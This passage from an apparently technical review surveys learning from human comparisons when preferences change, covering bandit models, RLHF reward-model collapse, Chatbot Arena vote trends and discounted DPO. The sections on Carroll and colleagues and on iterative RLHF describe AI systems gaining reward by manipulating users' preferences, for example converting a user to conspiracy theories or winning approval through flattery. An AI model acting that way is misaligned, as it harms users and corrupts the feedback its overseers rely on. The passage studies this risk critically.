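*DOPL* (Xiong, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by letting each option change separately. In its model, each of $N$ options has a visible state, such as a patient's current adherence to a treatment. The learner activates $B$ options per round. Each option then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on its current state and whether the learner activated it. Utility depends on the option and its state, and people compare activated options according to the Bradley-Terry model. The learner can influence the states, but people's preferences between any two option-state combinations stay fixed.

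Because one option can be in a good state while another is in a bad one, comparisons can link good and bad states. All utilities then follow from comparisons with a single reference. If $F$ is the probability that option $n$ in state $s$ beats the reference, then

$$r_n(s)=r_{\text{ref}}+\ln\frac{F}{1-F}.$$

The learner does not need to make every such comparison directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats the reference at 2 to 1, then A must beat the reference at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This inference reduces the number of comparisons per round from order $B^2$ to $B-1$.

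DOPL also estimates how the states move, adds a bonus to uncertain preferences, and solves a linear programme to decide which options to activate. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, measured against a ranking rule computed with full knowledge because the true optimum is intractable. In simulations of app marketing, sleep apnoea treatment and maternal health care, DOPL came close to this rule and outperformed methods that first estimate rewards by maximum likelihood.

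The model could describe readers who tire of a style and then recover, with the state being the time since the style was last used. It is less suited to moods the system cannot see, or to cases where one answer changes how people feel about all the others.

### Tastes that follow past choices

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a user whose preferences depend on everything they have picked before. The system offers a menu of $k$ items, and the user picks item $i$ with probability proportional to a score $s_i(v)$, where $v$ records each item's share of past picks. With $k=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry rule with strengths that depend on history. But the system tries to maximise its own reward, such as advertising revenue, and an adversary may change that reward in every round.

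No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how the scores depend on $v$. Good results late in the run may depend on early choices that the system cannot undo. For example, if 80% of a user's first 1,000 picks were witty, 600 picks of other kinds bring the share down to half, but after 100,000 picks with the same share, it takes 60,000.

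Agarwal and Brown therefore use a weaker benchmark, the best mix of picks that the system could produce from any history, subject to a minimum of variety. They achieve regret of order $T^{3/4}$ against this benchmark, provided that every item keeps some minimum appeal and the scores are simple enough to learn from a small range of histories. They see this as an argument for varied recommendations, because a user with varied habits is easier to steer back. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) extends the model to users whose older picks count for less.

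### Whose judgement should count?

Policy regret compares the system's performance with what would have happened under another policy, but it still measures performance in each round by the preferences people have in that round. If the system can change those preferences, it may do well by making people easy to please.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this as a Markov decision process in which each action affects both the state of the world and the next value of $\theta$, the parameter of the person's reward function $R_\theta$. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one scores $-100$. It also turns him into a believer, so each later one scores $+100$, and the total reward from converting him is positive from the third step onwards.

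If doing nothing scores zero, a system that leaves Bob alone for 10,000 rounds has no ordinary regret, because showing him a conspiracy theory would have scored −100 in any single round. Its policy regret is almost a million. Ordinary regret ignores what the system could gain by changing people. This makes it a poor measure in the headlines example, but its result for Bob is more acceptable than that of policy regret.

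Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Can reward converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in tastes the person would outgrow |
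| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must not alter how they evolve | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
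| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could have; all must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Judging by initial preferences does not even remove the incentive to change people. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later rates that life at $-10$ per step.

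Shortening the horizon is not a reliable remedy. It rules out slow forms of influence and can make others not worth the initial loss of reward, as with Bob. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. For simple cases in which one action changes the person permanently, the paper proves that making the change is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the new preferences yield a higher average reward. Regret over many rounds is a long-horizon objective.

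The paper argues from small constructed examples and does not measure how much deployed systems influence people. It also gives no online learning algorithm or regret bound for comparisons. It does suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. Training can then favour answers that win people over by flattery or false authority.

### When only the reward model changes

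A system can also alter the feedback it learns from without changing anyone's tastes. This can happen in iterative RLHF, where the reward model is retrained on comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, assume that the true utility $U$ is fixed. The policy shifts the reward model's training data instead. If people compared the same two answers before and after training, their choice probabilities would stay the same, whereas Bob's would change.

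The failure they describe starts with answers that the reward model overrates. The policy learns to produce more of them, and retraining on this narrow set can reinforce the error. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed during each policy update, so they ignore the effect of today's answers on tomorrow's rewards. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term and approximate it, for a single answer $y$, by

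$$-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\rVert^2,$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ its parameters. The term penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, more strongly when training on the answer would change its own score a lot. The paper extends the analysis to Bradley-Terry comparisons between an answer from the policy and one from a reference model. There the model's excess confidence that the policy's answer will win replaces $r_\phi-U$.

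Since nobody knows the true preferences, a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update. The derivation assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit, which large neural networks generally lack.

In a ten-dimensional simulation with a known optimum, standard training approached the optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility.

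The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a frozen Llama model in place of human judges. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers and trained on the one with the best score. Another model then compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering:

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
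| Correction using the judge's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from reward-model updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version used the judge when choosing among the eight answers, which standard training could not do, so some of its advantage may come from that extra information. The second version is the fairer comparison, and its lead is small, with a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

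Foresight helps in this model because the true utility is fixed, and a policy that anticipates retraining has an incentive to avoid answers whose scores will soon fall. If people's tastes could also change, the same foresight could give the policy an incentive to change them, as it does with Bob. The experiment could not test this because the frozen judge's preferences could not change.

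## Do real preferences shift, and has any of this been tested on language models?

People's preferences can change, unlike those of a frozen model used as a judge, but it is hard to measure whether they do. If answer B starts to beat answer A, the cause may be a change in people's tastes, but it may also be new users, different prompts, updated models or chance. There is little direct evidence that people's choices between the same two answers shift over months. There is better evidence that people change how harshly they judge answers, and that what they enjoy changes after repeated use.

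### A million votes on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

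Chen and colleagues then checked other explanations:

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Same pair of fixed models | 1.71 |
| New voters | Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| New voters or a different mix of models | Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Harder prompts | Easy, single-turn English prompts only | 1.30 |
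| Changes in how companies run the models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between one page change and the next | 1.03 |

The rise appears in every row, so changes in the judges probably explain much of it. The checks are imperfect because each "voter" is a network address and the log does not contain the prompts or answers.

A learner that receives only comparisons, however, may not need to track this change. In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold by 1 has the same effect as lowering every utility by 1, which leaves Bradley-Terry choices unchanged, so the learner can't detect the change.

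The choices themselves were stable in 2024. Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and the 95% interval for the change over 7.4 months runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 66.5% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.69, and a 1.9-point change would shift that difference by about 0.09. By comparison, A's win rate fell by 45 points in the earlier example of readers in March and June. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points during 2023, but those months had few votes and a small set of models.

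Tastes can change while the average stays stable. If the stronger model leads by the same amount on accuracy and brevity, its advantage is the same whether voters weight the two $(3,1)$ or $(1,3)$, so they could reverse their priorities without affecting how often it wins. To detect this change, one would need to know the features of the answers or show people the same answers again.

An oblivious adversary, whose choices do not depend on what the learner shows, seems a reasonable model of the trend toward harsher votes in the Arena data. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month, so they had probably formed their standards elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one round also did not make voters harsher in the next. But average model quality rose almost in step with the date, so the data cannot show that better models caused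 standards to rise.

### When the same person chooses again

Asking people to repeat a judgement is a more direct test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

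A disagreement rate of 32% might suggest that tastes change within days, but noise alone could produce it. If someone picks the better answer with probability $p$ on both occasions, the two choices agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2,$$

which is 0.68 when $p=0.8$. A person with completely fixed weights would therefore agree with themselves 68% of the time on pairs with a utility difference of about 1.4. Without a second set of repeats at a different delay, the experiment cannot separate noise from change.

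Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether some annotators have a preference at all. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. They found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of ratings used for RLHF research. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A company that switched to more careful annotators could therefore see what looks like a large shift in values, even if nobody had changed their mind.

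People can also lose track of a choice almost immediately. In an experiment with 50 annotators, Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) sometimes showed people an answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked why they preferred it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This is a reason to distrust annotators' explanations, but the experiment didn't measure how often they would choose differently if they saw both answers again.

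### Preferences that change with use

Experiments that expose people to a system repeatedly provide stronger evidence of change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

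At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness showed no comparable change, so people had not become harsher raters overall.

This resembles the rested model of bandits, in which an option's value changes as people use it. A system that learned only from first conversations would overestimate how engaging people later find warmth. But the warm versions stayed more engaging, so a learner that picked the more engaging style would not have needed to switch within the four weeks. Participants also rated only their own version and never compared two answers.

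In a 28-day study of 981 people, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) found that daily conversations with an AI made participants more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI and less willing to discuss them with a human, but only when the conversations were personal. This suggests that preferences can depend on past use, although a change in whom people want to talk to need not affect which of two answers they prefer.

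### Giving old comparisons less weight

In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (ICML 2025), Son, Bankes and colleagues used a language model to test non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), a method for learning from preferences that change over time. NS-DPO gives older comparisons less weight, whereas ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) weights all comparisons equally.

The lay summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* uses the example of how good language models are at mathematics, a question that had a different answer in 2020 than in 2025. People may value accuracy as much as before, while the old answer has become less accurate. In a linear utility model, this would mean that the features changed and $\theta$ did not. Discounting old data can help whether the features or $\theta$ changed, so its success would not show which one did.

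The method starts from a Bradley-Terry model with a reward that depends on time. If $r(q,a,t)$ is the reward in period $t$ for answer $a$ to prompt $q$, the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b\mid q,t)=\sigma\big(r(q,a,t)-r(q,b,t)\big).$$

The training data come from periods $1$ to $T-1$, and the aim is a policy that suits people in period $T$. For comparison $i$, let $a_i$ be the winner, $b_i$ the loser and $t_i$ the date. The loss is

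$$-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i|q_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i|q_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b_i|q_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b_i|q_i)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ are the usual reference model and penalty weight. The only addition to DPO is the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 periods. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

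Son and colleagues allow the parameter to change in any way, provided that its path length is at most a known budget $B_T$. They also assume that every period has a similar number of comparisons, that the reference model's answers cover every direction in feature space, and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are linear in known features up to normalisation. With $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, a policy trained on $n$ comparisons falls short of the best policy for period $T$ by at most order

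$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

up to logarithms. Unlike the regret bounds for online learning, this limits the loss of one finished policy in one period and does not count what people see during training. For $d=10$ and $B_T=1$, ignoring constants, it is 1 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.32 after a million. Standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink faster, like $n^{-1/2}$.

The budget also limits the benefit of more data. If preferences drift at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to the number of periods, and so to $n$, which makes the bound grow like $n^{1/4}$. Collecting comparisons over a longer time would make the bound worse, although collecting more in each period could still help in practice.

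### How well did discounting work?

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a synthetic problem with eight features and 2,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods. The parameter stayed fixed for 33 periods, rotated by a right angle over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. On comparisons from period 101, NS-DPO was over 80% accurate for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did much worse. The path length is about 3.1, so the theorem's formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94, which is within that range. A sliding window reached about the same accuracy but needed more training steps.

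The language-model tests used Llama-2-7b-chat and three public datasets, with changes in preference added artificially:

- For GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on world affairs, the labels moved gradually from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- For UltraFeedback, the labels switched from one reward model, PairRM, to another, ArmoRM, in period 51, 66 or 81.
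- For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the labels changed from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety, either suddenly or gradually.

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the policy's implicit reward ranks the two answers correctly. On the survey data, NS-DPO exceeded 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the period number to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO, perhaps because the test period, 101, never occurred in training. On HH-RLHF, NS-DPO led ordinary DPO by more than 10 points when preferences changed gradually, and its lead reached 20 points when most labels reversed shortly before the test. The two methods performed about equally when preferences did not change.

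A calculation for UltraFeedback shows where the advantage comes from. The experiment used $\gamma=0.95$, and the table gives the share of training weight on labels from after the switch:

| Period of the switch | Ordinary DPO | NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

If every label reverses in period 81, four-fifths of ordinary DPO's training data contradict current preferences. NS-DPO gives most weight to labels from after the reversal, but it would also fail if the reversal came in the last 13 periods, because the old labels would still have more than half the weight.

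These tests show that discounting can work on a language model when old labels are badly out of date, but they give much less evidence that real systems need it. All the labels came from reward models or survey probabilities, not from people whose preferences had changed. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well when the old and new labels disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. The Arena votes from 2024 show no sign of a reversal near that scale, although some changes could have cancelled out.

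The comparison also favours NS-DPO in two ways. First, the experimenters set $\gamma$ on HH-RLHF using the date of the switch, which would be unknown in deployment. For a switch in period 81, their formula gives $\gamma = 0.76$, which puts over 99% of the weight on current labels. Second, the language-model tests left out the sliding window, which is ordinary DPO trained only on recent data, although it had done well on the synthetic problem.

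The printed formula for the gradual change on HH-RLHF also appears to swap its two weights. If the formula is taken literally, the labels would jump to safety in period 33, return gradually to helpfulness, and jump to safety again in period 66. This may be only a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about which kind of drift the experiment tested.

### A new person instead of a new date

Preferences in a dataset can also vary because different people supply the labels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) models each person with a fixed linear utility that has its own $\theta$. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes a few of a person's choices as input and predicts the next one, without retraining for each new person.

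Their analysis uses a simple one-layer transformer. Let $z_l=+1$ or $-1$ record which answer won comparison $l$, and let $v_l$ be the feature difference. From $M$ examples, the network computes

$$\hat\theta=U^\top\,\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}z_lv_l,$$

where $U$ is a matrix learned from other people's choices. The average of $z_lv_l$ approaches $\mathbb E[\tanh(\langle\theta,v\rangle/2)\,v]$, which is not proportional to $\theta$. One matrix therefore can't give the right answer for everyone, however many examples it receives.

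Suppose each example varies one of two features by 1, and the network was trained on people with a weight of 1 on both. For a new person with weights $(4,1)$, the network would estimate about $(2.1,1)$. Now suppose this person chooses between two answers, the first better by 0.3 on the first feature and the second better by 1 on the second feature. The person prefers the first answer by 0.2, but the network would predict the second.

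Maximum likelihood can recover a new person's weights from enough choices if the examples cover every feature direction, because different weights then always give different averages. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that choices alone are not enough to adapt to unseen people is therefore too strong. Their proof applies only to a network that uses a single fixed matrix.

They solve this, as Echenique and colleagues do, by recording how long each choice takes. Under the drift-diffusion model, the utility difference equals half the average of $z$ divided by the average response time. This difference is linear in $\theta$, so one matrix can work for everyone. Estimating the averages requires several people with the same $\theta$ to judge each pair.

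| Test with GPT-2 | Familiar kinds of people | New kinds of people |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Synthetic data, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, 16 examples, choices only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices, 16 examples, with response times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The food data are real but come from only 42 people, who were not judging answers from a language model. In principle, the same method could follow a person whose tastes change if its input always contained that person's latest 16 choices. It would then act as a sliding window of length 16. Sun and colleagues tested only variation between people, so it is unknown how well this would work.

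### Tests of adversarial algorithms

NS-DPO has been tested on language models, but its guarantee requires a budget for how far preferences move, so those tests do not test the adversarial model. Sun and colleagues' method assumes that a person's weights stay fixed across the examples. Neither method has a guarantee for an arbitrary sequence $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$.

Some adversarial algorithms have been tested on real data. Gajane and colleagues ran REX3 on data from information retrieval, where the options are ways of ranking search results. Saha and Gupta used simulated preferences to compare REX3 with algorithms built for tracking. Neither experiment used answers from a language model. Li and colleagues' simulated deployment did, but with fixed preferences.

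The gradient method relies on comparisons between very similar options, so a test on a language model would also have to check whether real choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve when the two options are almost equally preferred.

### What would a convincing test need?

A convincing test would start with real, dated comparisons in which the same people judge the same stored answers more than once, with some repeats after a few days and others after several months. If preferences are fixed, people should agree with their earlier choices about as often at both delays, provided they have forgotten those choices. Lower agreement after several months would be evidence of change.

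The test would have to be large. Suppose people pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the better answer changes for one pair in ten. Agreement then falls only from 68% to 64.4%. A study would need about 2,700 repeats at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. The memory study had 75 at one delay.

Including new participants in each period would show how much of the change comes from new arrivals. Chen and colleagues suggest asking separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable. This would distinguish rising standards from changes in ranking. It would also help to ask people whether a new preference is meant to last. In part of *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember their users' preferences, participants labelled the preferences the agent had recorded as genuine, temporary, specific to a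 context or incorrect. Other parts of the study use scripted drift.

The simplest baseline for any method that tracks preferences is ordinary training on recent comparisons alone. Each method should choose its window or discount factor using only data available at the time. Another useful baseline is a method that treats reversals as errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that ignores dates and estimates the chance that a label is wrong from features such as answer length. Shuffling the dates would provide a further check. If discounting helps just as much with shuffled dates, its advantage cannot come from tracking change.

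Accuracy on held-out pairs is too coarse to be the only measure. When Wu swapped 10% of the training labels at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, even though the answer it scored higher changed in 11% of pairs. A moderate shift in preferences could similarly go unnoticed, so people should also judge the answers that the trained models produce.

Measuring regret is even harder, because an online learner chooses which pairs to show, and an old log contains judgements only on the pairs people saw. An experimenter could get around this by fixing a small set of answers and collecting judgements on every pair in every period. Ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs, so collecting 100 judgements per pair every month for a year would take 54,000 judgements. The experimenter could then estimate any pair's win probability in any month to within about 5 points, and run adversarial,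 tracking and fixed-preference learners on the same record of real preferences.
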